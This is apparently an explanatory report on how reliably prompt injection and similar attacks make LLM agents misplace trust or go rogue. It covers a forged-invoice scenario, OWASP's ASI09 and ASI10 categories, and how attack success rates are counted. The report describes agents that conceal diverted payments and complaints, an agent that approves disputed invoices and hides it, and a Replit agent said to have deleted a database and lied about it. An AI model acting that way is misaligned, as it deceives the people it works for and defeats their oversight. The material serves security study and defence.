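# How reliably can attacks induce misplaced trust or rogue behaviour in LLM agents?

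## What would count as misplaced trust or rogue behaviour in an agent?

An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent runs in a loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent has finished or needs a decision from a person. Firms already use agents to write software and are moving them into finance and healthcare. Such work exposes agents to text from strangers and gives them the power to act.

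That combination attracts attackers. Security researchers have attacked agents in many tests, and their published success rates differ widely, partly because the tests do not all measure the same event. An agent might pay a forged invoice, a bookkeeper might approve the payment, or an agent might keep diverting money for a month. These are different failures, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

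A wholesaler might use an LLM agent to process about forty supplier invoices a week. The agent reads each invoice in the accounts mailbox, compares it with the purchase order and queues a payment at the bank. At four o'clock it summarises the day's payments, and a bookkeeper reads the summary and releases the batch.

### Model, harness, tools, memory and permissions

The model in this arrangement only produces text. The harness (some papers say scaffold or framework) is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. A model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as the software that makes up for this by carrying out tool calls, maintaining memory, passing messages and logging each step.

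Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, reduce the harness to two functions. The context function φ gathers everything the model will read at a given step. The action function ψ turns the model's output into something that happens, and it can also alter the proposed step, block it or ask a person to confirm it. A single step runs like this:

c = φ(τ, ρ), then y ~ M(c), then a = ψ(y, τ, ρ)

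Here τ is the history of the task so far, and ρ is what the agent keeps between tasks: its memory and its installed skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that it loads to learn a job. The context is c, the model is M, the model's output is y, and the resulting action is a. The result of the action joins the history, and the next step begins. For the wholesaler, φ gives the model the text of an invoice along with the wholesaler's instructions, and ψ turns the model's reply into an entry in the payment queue. An attacker who wants to move money has to get content into the context through φ and have the model produce a reply that ψ turns into a payment entry.

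The possible damage depends on the agent's tools and permissions. *MemLineage* (2026) labels some tools as sensitive, including financial transfers, and defines the security goal as preventing unauthorised calls to them. The wholesaler's assistant may read the mailbox, edit supplier records and queue payments, but it may not release those payments. A stricter harness could add rules. Anthropic gives the example of an expense assistant that must flag anything over a hundred dollars, or that must get the user's confirmation before submitting any claim.

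An agent's memory outlasts the task, so it is a separate target for attack. The assistant keeps notes on each supplier's bank account and who approves what. Such notes often have no special protection. According to *MalTool* (2026), an agent's memory, its reference documents and its user's credentials are often stored together in the device's ordinary file system.

Any of these parts can change while the model stays the same. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes that two products built on the same model can feel completely different because their harnesses differ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. A study therefore tests a configuration, meaning one combination of model, harness, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools and permissions.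 A published success rate applies to that configuration, even when the headline names only the model.

### How outside text can redirect an agent

When the assistant reads an invoice, the text reaches the model through the same channel as the wholesaler's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to this shared channel, which lets an attacker put instructions where only data should be. Planting instructions to redirect a model is called prompt injection. The injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, and indirect when it sits in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or an invoice.

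Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command where a web form expects a name, and a careless program runs it. NIST draws the comparison, but David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous. A program can prevent SQL injection by passing input strictly as data, which the database engine will then never run. A language model has no equivalent protection. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and training it to favour some of that text over the rest makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

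David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The model has powers that the attacker lacks, and the attacker can get it to use them. The worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. In the wholesaler's case, the attacker could edit supplier records and queue payments, but would still need the bookkeeper to release them.

An attacker can also deceive an agent without planting an instruction. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a workshop on attacking a vendor-payment system, gives the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the description falsely claims that the chief financial officer has already approved it. A filter that looks only for commands would miss this claim. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, allows for both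 an agent that processes untrusted content as an instruction and one that processes it as evidence or authority.

### One forged invoice, three failures

An attacker emails the wholesaler an invoice made to look like the usual one from a packaging supplier. It contains a notice of new bank details and, where a person is unlikely to look, instructions meant for the model. The assistant treats the notice as genuine, changes the supplier's record and queues a payment of €8,400 to the attacker's account.

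At this point the agent has trusted a forged document. Judged by its behaviour, an agent trusts a source when it acts on what the source supplies without the check that the task called for. The source can also be another agent. For example, a separate assistant might screen the wholesaler's mail and forward the invoice with a note that the bank details are correct. If the payment assistant acts on that note, the failure is one of inter-agent trust, which is an agent's readiness to act on what another agent tells it. Truong-Le and colleagues describe how such failures spread when one agent's compromised output becomes the next agent's instruction or evidence.

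At four o'clock the bookkeeper receives the summary, which lists eight invoices, all matched to purchase orders, with no exceptions. The bookkeeper releases the batch. A person has now trusted a compromised agent's summary, and the payments go out with genuine human approval.

This pattern is realistic, and in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a public attack competition around it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted message gets the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and omit it from an otherwise normal summary. They reason that users mostly see only the final response, and that logs of tool calls are too long and complicated for people to inspect. The competition scored the agents' responses without testing them on real users, so it shows what information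 a bookkeeper would have had but not how the bookkeeper would have acted on it.

Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent did and wrote during a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the bookkeeper, the outcome is the account number in the payment queue, regardless of the summary.

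The harm to the wholesaler could end with one lost payment, but the planted text also led the assistant to save a note in its memory. From then on, it accepts changes of bank details from the attacker's address and leaves them out of its summaries. The next week it diverts payments to two more suppliers, and when one of them writes to ask about the missing money, it files the message as resolved. This is rogue behaviour because the agent keeps pursuing a harmful aim outside its task. NIST defines an agent as software that takes self-directed actions in service of a goal specified from outside. The assistant is still self-directed, but it no longer serves the wholesaler's goal.

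One email produced all three failures in turn, but they don't always occur together. If the bookkeeper had checked the account number against the paper file and stopped the payment, the agent would still have trusted a forgery, but the bookkeeper would not have misplaced any trust. If the summary had openly listed the change of bank details and the bookkeeper had approved it, the bookkeeper would have had an honest report and made an ordinary mistake about a supplier. And an attacker who has already taken control of the assistant by some other route can mislead the bookkeeper without a forged invoice. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, has one category for the bookkeeper's failure, "human-agent trust exploitation", and another for "rogue agents".

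### One wrong payment or a changed agent

A single payment to the wrong account, even an expensive one, does not make an agent rogue. If the agent starts each day with a clean context and its memory has not been altered, a wrong payment on Tuesday does not affect Wednesday's invoices. Lasting deviation needs something that survives the end of the task, such as a false note in memory, an altered skill or a change to the model.

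This is why the harm can come long after the attack. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted the attacks in their sources into 284 types, of which 34 work by poisoning memory or stored documents. Of those 34, 31 take effect when the agent later retrieves or recalls the poisoned entry. These counts cover attacks that researchers have documented and don't measure how often anyone uses them. A tester who watches the assistant only on Tuesday would miss the damage done the following week.

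Persistence alone is still not enough to make an agent rogue. An assistant whose only fault is a false account number in its memory will pay the wrong account every month, but it is faithfully carrying out its task on bad information, and correcting the record fixes the problem. Few people could tell it from a rogue assistant by looking at a month of bank statements. A better test is how the assistant responds when something gets in the way. A misinformed assistant reports a bounced payment or a complaint from the supplier, while a rogue one hides the complaint or finds another way to pay.

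In the examples so far, an attacker induced the rogue behaviour. Rogue behaviour can also be spontaneous, meaning that it arises without an attacker. Suppose the wholesaler asks the assistant to clear the backlog by the end of the month, and the assistant starts marking disputed invoices as approved and omits this from its summaries. Microsoft's summary of the OWASP list covers both origins when it describes agents "drifting or being compromised". A misunderstanding is not rogue behaviour. Anthropic separates the risk that an agent misreads what its user wants from the risk of prompt injection, and an assistant that pays in dollars because the request left out the currency has misread the request. In the backlog case, it is hard to tell whether the assistant misread the request or went rogue. Concealment is probably the best evidence available, because an assistant that thought the wholesaler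 wanted the approvals would have had no reason to leave them out of its summaries.

The right response depends on the behaviour's origin. Cutting off the attacker's route may end induced behaviour once the false notes are gone, but it doesn't address the backlog.

### What the attacker can reach

An attack also presupposes some kind of access, and the kinds differ a good deal in what they cost to obtain.

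| What the attacker can do | In the invoice case | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Write content that the agent reads | Email a forged invoice | Resource control |
| Talk to the agent | Type requests to it, for instance through a help desk for suppliers | Query access |
| Change its setup or memory | Plant a false note about a supplier, or supply a doctored tool or skill | No separate term |
| Alter its training | Slip examples into the training data, or tamper with the model itself | Training data control; model control |

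NIST wrote its list for generative AI in general, which may be why it has no separate entries for an agent's memory and installed skills. Ruan and colleagues, who write about agents, treat memory and skills as separate targets. They assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the model's parameters or the harness.

An attacker needs an email address and some knowledge of the supplier to write an invoice. Changing the agent's setup takes more, but it is easier than it might seem because agents load tools and skills from third parties. Microsoft describes an attack pattern against a finance team's vendor-invoice agent in which the attacker tampers with a tool's metadata, the text the model uses to learn what the tool is for. A malicious tool can also do harm directly because, as *MalTool* explains, it inherits privileges of the agent that runs it, including access to the files that store memory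 and credentials. A doctored skill may keep doing its advertised job during the attack.

An attacker who can alter the training has the deepest kind of access and can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in a model or agent that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The assistant might pay every supplier correctly for a year and divert money only when an invoice carries a particular reference number, so a test without that number would not reveal the backdoor. Truong-Le and colleagues also found backdoors in skills, tools and workflows, which an attacker can reach without access to the model.

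The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, runs or scenarios that meet a study's criterion for success. Studies must state which unit they use; Dziemian and colleagues, for example, divide successful attacks by total attempts. For the forged invoice, the criterion could be a queued payment, a released payment or a false note still in memory a week later, and the same hundred invoices could yield a different rate under each.

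## How do OWASP and other taxonomies classify these attacks?

Several research groups now classify failures like the wholesaler's under codes such as ASI09 and ASI10. The codes come from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published on 9 December 2025 by OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI). They work well as an index but less well for comparing success rates, because two studies can use the same code for different events.

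### Who wrote the list, and what is on it

John Sotiropoulos chaired the work on the list, with Keren Katz as co-lead, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners with helping to develop it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that an early public draft received thousands of comments. A review board then advised on the text, with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, among others. Sotiropoulos (2026), in the slide set *Agentic Security*, describes the method as a combination of real incidents and expert views. The list is therefore based on an informed consensus about what matters rather than a count of attacks.

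The ten categories are:

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker's text steers the agent towards the attacker's aims.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent acts with credentials or authority that it should not have.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, model or other outside component brings in malicious behaviour.
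- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: false information in memory or stored documents steers later work.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one fault spreads through a chain of agents.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person trusts an agent's output too much and approves something harmful.
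- ASI10, Rogue Agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose.

Some documents from around the launch still carry draft names, such as "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06.

OWASP does not appear to have revised the list since December 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures and demonstrated attacks, still used that version in September 2026. OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2* that November, but it is a separate guide for people who build and defend agents.

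### ASI09, where a person trusts the agent

Agents tend to present their summaries and recommendations confidently, and people treat them as authoritative. According to Sotiropoulos, attackers exploit this by feeding the agent misleading context, which it repeats to the user. The example in the slides is similar to the wholesaler's case. An assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a poisoned memory entry has influenced that verification. A finance operator then approves the fraudulent payment.

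An attacker isn't strictly necessary. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, says that either attackers or misaligned agents can use a person's trust, and one of its examples is a coding assistant that introduces subtle backdoors. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, another vendor's summary, gives four common patterns:

- The agent's reasoning is opaque, so users have to trust outputs that they cannot question.
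- The system does not ask for confirmation before a sensitive action.
- Human-like cues persuade users to disclose secrets or do something unsafe.
- The agent fabricates a plausible explanation.

A fabricated explanation deceives the person who approves an action, while a missing confirmation means nobody approves it.

Investigators may struggle to recognise such cases afterwards. The person performs the final action, so the logs show that the user approved it, as SecureFlag's *Human-Agent Trust Exploitation Vulnerability in LLM* points out. In the wholesaler's records, the €8,400 payment would look like the bookkeeper's decision. This may be one reason why Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident for ASI09 in their launch post, although they do for six of the ten categories.

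Most of the recommended mitigations change what the person sees before approving an action. SecureFlag, a security-training company, advises multi-step approval for payments and warns against treating the model's explanation as a guarantee of safety. The system should instead provide a short risk summary and verifiable information about where the data came from. For the forged invoice, the payment screen could show that the supplier's account number changed that morning and that the only source was an email. SecureFlag also recommends tamper-evident logs that record the agent's recommendation next to the action the person approved, so that investigators can later see the agent's part in the decision.

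*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to a widely discussed agent platform, treats repetitive authorisation prompts as a weakness in themselves because users tire of them. A bookkeeper who has to confirm every step of forty invoices a week will probably stop reading the prompts. SecureFlag recommends more oversight when the risk is higher, for example when a source is unverified or an action has a large impact. Under such a rule, the wholesaler's assistant would interrupt the bookkeeper about new bank details but leave routine payments in the daily batch.

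### ASI10, where the agent departs from its task

*Rogue agents*, a lesson from the software-security company Snyk, defines rogue agents as malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among people or other agents. Each action may look reasonable in isolation, so a control that checks actions one at a time can approve them all.

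Goal hijack (ASI01) and rogue agents (ASI10) differ mostly in timing. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that a prompt injection, a goal hijack or a tampered component may start the agent's divergence, and that ASI10 covers how the agent behaves afterwards. The same intrusion therefore counts as ASI01 alone if it causes a single bad action, and also as ASI10 if it causes a lasting change in behaviour.

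Snyk illustrates the change with a fictional agent called Indexer, which reads approved document stores and maintains a company's search index. Indexer finds a planted page, written like an internal memo, that recommends broader coverage and more weight on popular content. It treats the memo as guidance about its own job and applies it to every later document. It begins to follow links outside the approved stores, which its permissions allow, and other agents start to rely on the larger index. Eventually it marks security advisories as low relevance because few people open them, and a team responding to an incident misses an active warning. Investigators find no exploit or policy violation.

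Snyk calls Indexer "effectively a rogue agent", but the case is borderline. Indexer hides nothing, and nothing in the story suggests it would resist correction. It looks more like the misinformed assistant that pays the wrong account every month than the one that hides a supplier's complaint. If such cases count, ASI10 covers a lot of ordinary but persistent error.

OWASP's own example involves no attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software-development platform, deleted a live production database during a change freeze. Sotiropoulos says that the agent had hallucinated a maintenance task, and quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that it "hid it and lied about it". The slides also caution against reading too much into such behaviour, putting "deceptive" in quotation marks and discussing it together with hallucination, which an emphasis on supplying answers makes worse.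 On that view, an agent's false report can be the same kind of failure as an invented citation.

To mitigate these attacks, Snyk proposes a manifest that lists the agent's expected inputs, tools and outputs in a form that software can check. The surrounding system rejects anything outside the manifest, even when the agent's permissions would allow it. This would have stopped Indexer from reading outside the approved stores, but it would not have caught the skewed relevance scores, since producing such scores is Indexer's job. To catch those, Snyk suggests checking regularly that known critical documents can still be found. The wholesaler could similarly send a test supplier complaint and check whether it reaches the bookkeeper.

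Snyk advises operators who suspect an agent to revoke its credentials, isolate it, and preserve its memory and recent tool calls for investigation. A person should approve its return to service. A second agent can watch for drift, but it can drift too, so Snyk would give it a narrow task and let it only raise alerts. Snyk concedes that most teams have never written a specification of intent for any system.

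### One invoice, five codes

To catalogue real cases, Kumar and colleagues set out the minimum evidence that each code requires. For ASI01, an attacker's instructions or content must redirect the agent's objective, decisions or actions. ASI06 requires corrupted context that the agent can store or retrieve and that affects later reasoning or tool use. For ASI07, someone must interfere with a message travelling between agents. ASI09 applies when a person over-relies on deceptive or incorrect output and takes the consequential action.

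Applied to the forged invoice from the packaging supplier, these rules give the following result.

| What happens | Code | Why it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant accepts the planted text and changes the supplier's bank details | ASI01 | The attacker's content redirects its actions |
| It queues €8,400 for the new account | ASI02 | It misuses a tool that it is allowed to use |
| It saves a note to accept later changes from the attacker's address | ASI06 | The stored note affects later work |
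| The bookkeeper reads a clean summary and releases the batch | ASI09 | A person relies on deceptive output and takes the final step |
| The assistant diverts more payments and files a complaint as resolved | ASI10 | It acts harmfully and deceptively outside its task |

A stricter or looser coder might change a row. Someone could add ASI03, for instance, arguing that the attacker has borrowed the assistant's authority over supplier records. But any reasonable coder would assign several codes, as is usual. Of the 451 records that Kumar and colleagues could classify under the OWASP list, 350 carry more than one.

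The categories overlap because of how OWASP defined them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* that some categories describe where a risk enters, others which component it affects, and others what harm results. One attack can involve all three, so ASI01 and ASI09 can both describe the theft of the €8,400. Adding their counts together would count such attacks twice.

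Misplaced trust between agents is harder to classify under the list. Suppose the mail-screening assistant accepts the forged invoice and tells the payment assistant that the bank details are correct. This message is false, but it doesn't meet Kumar and colleagues' rule for ASI07 because it really comes from the screening assistant and arrives unaltered. ASI08 could apply because a fault has spread from one agent to another. If an attacker had forged the screening assistant's message instead, ASI07 would fit, even though the payment assistant would have made the same mistake.

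*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) sorts threats by who is interacting with whom, so agent-to-agent threats get their own category. It distinguishes impersonating a trusted agent, tampering with messages between legitimate agents, and threats that spread from one agent to the next. The fooled screening assistant probably belongs in the last group.

### Two readings of the same category

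Li and colleagues wrote one rule for auditing agents for each of the ten OWASP categories. Their system, Agent-BOM, represents an agent's activity as a graph that links what the agent read, remembered, decided and did. To apply a rule, an auditor starts from a suspicious point in the graph, traces backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, and then checks a set of conditions.

Li and colleagues' rule for ASI09 concerns agents that "overly trust unverified external inputs" or bypass human confirmation to execute high-risk commands. Here the misplaced trust is the agent's rather than the person's. In one of their test scenarios, run on OpenClaw with GPT-5, a malicious agent sends another agent an instruction to send emails without asking the user. The second agent takes this for the user's preference and stores it in memory. When the user later asks for an email, the agent sends it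 without the confirmation it should have sought. Li and colleagues label the middle step, the acceptance of the instruction, as human-agent trust exploitation. It would not be ASI09 under Kumar and colleagues' rule, because nobody in the scenario reads a misleading report or approves anything because of one.

Kumar and colleagues read ASI09 as covering a person who relies on bad output, while Li and colleagues read it as covering an agent that acts without a proper check. Both readings have some basis in the category. PointGuard AI includes missing confirmation among the patterns of ASI09, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* illustrates the threat with missing confirmation and consent fatigue, though it describes the target as the user. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* states that trust between humans and agents can be exploited in both directions. Kumar and colleagues' reading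 is closer to OWASP's one-line definition, in which attackers exploit "user over-trust in agent outputs" to obtain human approvals.

Interpretations of ASI10 also differ. Kumar and colleagues include agents that an adversary operates. Li and colleagues require the problem to come from a malicious or subverted core configuration, such as a backdoored system prompt, "rather than a dynamic external injection". They also require the agent to spread its behaviour to others. The wholesaler's assistant would not meet these conditions because the attack came through an emailed invoice. The Replit agent, OWASP's own example, would not meet them either because nobody had given it a malicious configuration.

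*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises ASI10 as "rogue agent misalignment", which fits the Replit case well but is a poor fit for an agent that a criminal built to steal. That agent is harmful, but it does what its operator wants, so whether it is rogue depends on whose intentions define its proper function. A count that included both agents would mix failures of control with crimes committed using a tool that worked as intended, and the two need different remedies.

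### What a rate "for ASI09" can mean

The effect on a success rate can be large. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant is allowed to pay small sums itself but must ask the bookkeeper about larger ones, and an attacker sends it 100 forged invoices for large sums. The assistant rejects 40, pays 10 without asking, and sends 50 to the bookkeeper with a reassuring summary. The bookkeeper approves 45 of those 50. Four studies could each report a different rate for ASI09 from these invented figures.

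| What the study counts | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper approves because of the summary, as in the rule of Kumar and colleagues | 45 of 100 invoices | 45% |
| The same event, counted only among payments that the bookkeeper reviews | 45 of 50 reviews | 90% |
| The assistant skips the required confirmation, as in the conditions of Li and colleagues | 10 of 100 invoices | 10% |
| The assistant acts on a forged invoice at all, on a loose reading of Li and colleagues' opening definition | 60 of 100 invoices | 60% |

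None of these studies would have made an arithmetic error. The 90% and the 10% cover different sets of invoices, because the 90% excludes every case in which the assistant failed to ask.

The choice of reading also determines which experiments can produce a rate. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, a person has to take the consequential action, so a test without people cannot measure ASI09. It can show that an agent's summary was misleading, as Dziemian and colleagues' public competition did. A test of Li and colleagues' version needs only agents and a record of whether confirmation took place, which makes it much cheaper to run. Improvement on one measure is little evidence of improvement on the other, since a better-trained agent might always ask for confirmation and still mislead the bookkeeper when asking.

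A study can remove most of the ambiguity in a sentence by stating who trusted whom, who took the final action and which cases it counted. Readers can then use the taxonomy code to find the study without relying on it to interpret the result.

### Where other lists put the two threats

OWASP also maintains an older Top 10 for applications built on language models. In its 2025 edition, which Sotiropoulos summarises, the closest entry to ASI09 is misinformation, which is false but credible output that misleads users. That entry covers both a chatbot that gives a wrong answer and a compromised assistant that hides a change of bank details. The closest entry to ASI10 is excessive agency, which concerns the power a system gains through its tools. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they had already discussed excessive agency but felt they had to examine the security of agents in more depth.

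Excessive agency is easily confused with rogue behaviour. Excessive agency exists before anything goes wrong, and a firm can reduce it by removing permissions. An agent with modest permissions can still go rogue, as Indexer does even though it cannot change anyone's access rights or reach outside networks. Removing unnecessary permissions limits the damage a rogue agent can do, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to go rogue.

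MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, organises the techniques that adversaries use. It fits the forged invoice, where an attacker planted the text, but fits the Replit deletion poorly because no adversary was involved. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues made links to ATLAS optional in their registry, but gave every record within the scope of the OWASP list at least one OWASP code. NIST has terms for an attacker's access, and under these the invoice would count as resource control whether or not the bookkeeper released the payment.

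These schemes are not fully independent. OWASP built its Top 10 on a longer taxonomy of agentic threats and mitigations that it had published earlier in 2025, and updated that taxonomy to match. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failure modes refers to the same OWASP document. When two lists name the same threat, the second list's entry may come from the first, so the agreement adds little evidence that the threat is common.

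### Rank and likelihood

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes the ten agentic categories as ranked, which would make human-agent trust exploitation ninth and rogue agents tenth. The ranking doesn't show that these two are the least likely, because the experts who decided it had no count of how many agents are running worldwide or how many fail.

A risk can rank high in the newer list for language-model applications even when incidents are limited. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported in August that prompt injection had kept first place. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the same edition, according to *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026). That rise could reflect more incidents, worse expected damage or the spread of agents into more sensitive work.

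The number of times each code appears in an incident catalogue does not provide the missing likelihoods either. Kumar and colleagues use the OWASP categories as a searchable index and warn against reading the totals as estimates of risk. Their categories overlap, automatic rules assign some of the codes, and the registry contains only what somebody chose to disclose. If investigators blame the bookkeeper for a fraudulent payment and never look at the summary, the registry will not list the case under ASI09. OWASP has a separate system, AIVSS, for scoring the severity of agentic risks.

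A short list still has practical value. Sotiropoulos says the aim is to focus on ten risks, with examples and workable mitigations, backed by longer documents for those who need them. Few firms about to deploy an invoice assistant would work through the 284 attack types that Truong-Le and colleagues found, but a list of ten at least prompts someone to ask whether the bookkeeper can see a changed account number. However, keeping to ten requires broad categories. ASI09 covers faked explanations, emotional manipulation and missing confirmation prompts, so a researcher who wants to measure it has to choose among them.

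## How is attack success measured, and how far can a published rate be relied on?

Even after researchers have chosen which event to measure, an attack success rate depends on what they count as one try, how much of the harm must happen, who checks it, and how they treat tries in which the agent never opened the document containing the attack, such as an invoice. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points even when the agent stays the same.

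In *SoK*, a review of security research on multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 44 evaluations. In 13 of them, researchers had calculated their own attack success rate, and the term covered different units and conditions of success. A 60% rate in one benchmark may therefore describe a different event from a 60% rate in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers can rank, compare or combine these rates only if the definitions match. They want researchers to put the unit in the name, as in "per-run" or "per-message" attack success rate, and to define the event they counted.

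### Attempts, runs and scenarios

An attempt is one delivery of an attack. A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish, and it may contain several attempts. A scenario is a task combined with an attacker's goal, and researchers may run the same scenario many times.

The choice matters even within one experiment. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and deliver them to an agent so that its developers can find weaknesses. They ran each service three times on 46 scenarios in ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a bank. Their results support at least five different rates. The first four rows below are for one service, PyRIT.

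| What counts as a success | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A run with any verified violation | 35 of 138 runs | 25.4% |
| A run with the complete violation | 29 of 138 runs | 21.0% |
| A scenario in which at least one of the three runs succeeded | 15 of 46 scenarios | 32.6% |
| A scenario in which all three runs succeeded | 8 of 46 scenarios | 17.4% |
| A scenario in which any of the four services succeeded at least once | 18 of 46 scenarios | 39.1% |

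The first row shows how often a single attack run would work. For a firm deciding what to repair, the last row is more useful, because one success is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. Per-run rates also don't account for the number of attempts in each run. A service that talked to the agent directly could send up to ten messages, while a service that planted text for the agent to read got only one chance.

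Attempts are a natural unit for a public competition, but a per-attempt success rate depends on how the contestants behave. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models, so the success rate per model is 100%, however rare the successes were. If a contestant fails fifty times and then finds an attack that works, the per-attempt rate counts fifty failures and one success, which makes the model look fairly safe even though the contestant now has a working attack.

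### What has to happen

A study could count an attack on the wholesaler's assistant as successful when the assistant writes that it will update a supplier's bank details, when it calls the tool but gets an error, or only when it changes the record. Zhou and colleagues require a completed change, so for a leak they check whether the protected information reached someone who should not have it.

A run can count as a completed violation even if the attacker achieves only part of the goal. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make a coding agent reveal four credentials, and every run that Zhou and colleagues counted as a success revealed only one. This is why the first two rows of the table differ. Counting these runs is reasonable, since one credential may be all an attacker needs, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell that the leaks were partial.

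Some researchers also count an attack as successful only if the harm came about in a particular way. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 270 cases in which one malicious skill gets an agent to save tainted content and another exploits that content in a later session. Across seven models, the intended harm occurred in 46.7% to 77.4% of cases. When they counted only cases where the harm came through the saved content as planned, the range fell to 35.6% to 61.1%. The lower rates are better evidence on whether saved files are the weak point, but the higher ones matter more to users, who are harmed either way.

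An average success rate can also mislead because it depends on which harms are tested. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 in which researchers tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to send out the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but it combined a high rate for downloading and running a malicious script with a low rate for the file theft. Including more tasks like the script would have raised the average even if the agent were no more vulnerable.

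### Who decides that it happened

When the harm is an action in software, the most reliable check is usually the resulting state. Zhou and colleagues wrote an evaluator for each scenario that reads the application's records through access that neither the agent nor the attacker has. The evaluator for unauthorised refunds looks for payments marked as refunded during a task that did not allow refunds. In the banking application, the evaluator records the existing transactions only after the attacker has planted the malicious content, so that it does not count the attacker's own entries as the agent's actions.

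A state check finds only the harms its author thought to look for, and some harms leave little trace in a database. If the wholesaler's assistant leaves a change of bank details out of its summary, the payment queue will show the new account number but not the omission, so a person or a program has to read the summary to catch it.

The simplest way to measure attack success is to search the agent's output for chosen words or phrases. This is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it counts a refusal that quotes the attack as a success and misses a misleading summary that uses different wording.

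A second language model can act as judge and recognise the fresh wording. However, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such judges can be manipulated too. The risk is greatest when an automated attack receives the judge's score as feedback, because it can then raise the score by misleading the judge without making progress against the agent. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule this out.

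Even an honest judge with a small error rate can distort a low result. If the true success rate is p, the judge recognises a share s of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then:

reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

A judge that recognises 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes would report a rate of 59% when the true rate is 60%. If the true rate were 2%, the same judge would report 6.8%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes. Judging errors therefore matter most for the best-defended agents, where a few percentage points may separate one product from another.

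### Attacks that never reached the agent

An attack can also fail for lack of exposure, meaning that the agent never encountered the attacker's content during the run. Suppose an attacker sends the wholesaler 100 forged invoices, the mail filter removes 40, and the assistant reads the remaining 60 and pays 24. The attack succeeds with 24% of the invoices sent and 40% of those read.

Both figures are useful. The 24% describes the whole system, including its filter, and the 40% describes what happens when the filter misses an attack. A study that presented the 24% as a property of the model would make the model look more resistant than it is, because the filter stops some of the attacks.

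Zhou and colleagues do not count a failed delivery or a timeout as resistance. They excluded ten invalid or incomplete attempts, leaving three valid runs for every pairing of service and scenario. But excluding a timeout could hide a successful attack if the attacker's aim is to trap the agent in an endless loop, because the timeout may then be the harm itself.

An attack can also fail because it is weak. None of the four services had any success in the 14 scenarios set in the bank, a smart home and a system for managing servers. Those agents may be robust, or the services may not have found the right approach. Zhou and colleagues say such a result shows only that the service did not demonstrate the attack under the tested conditions.

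### Fixed and adaptive attacks

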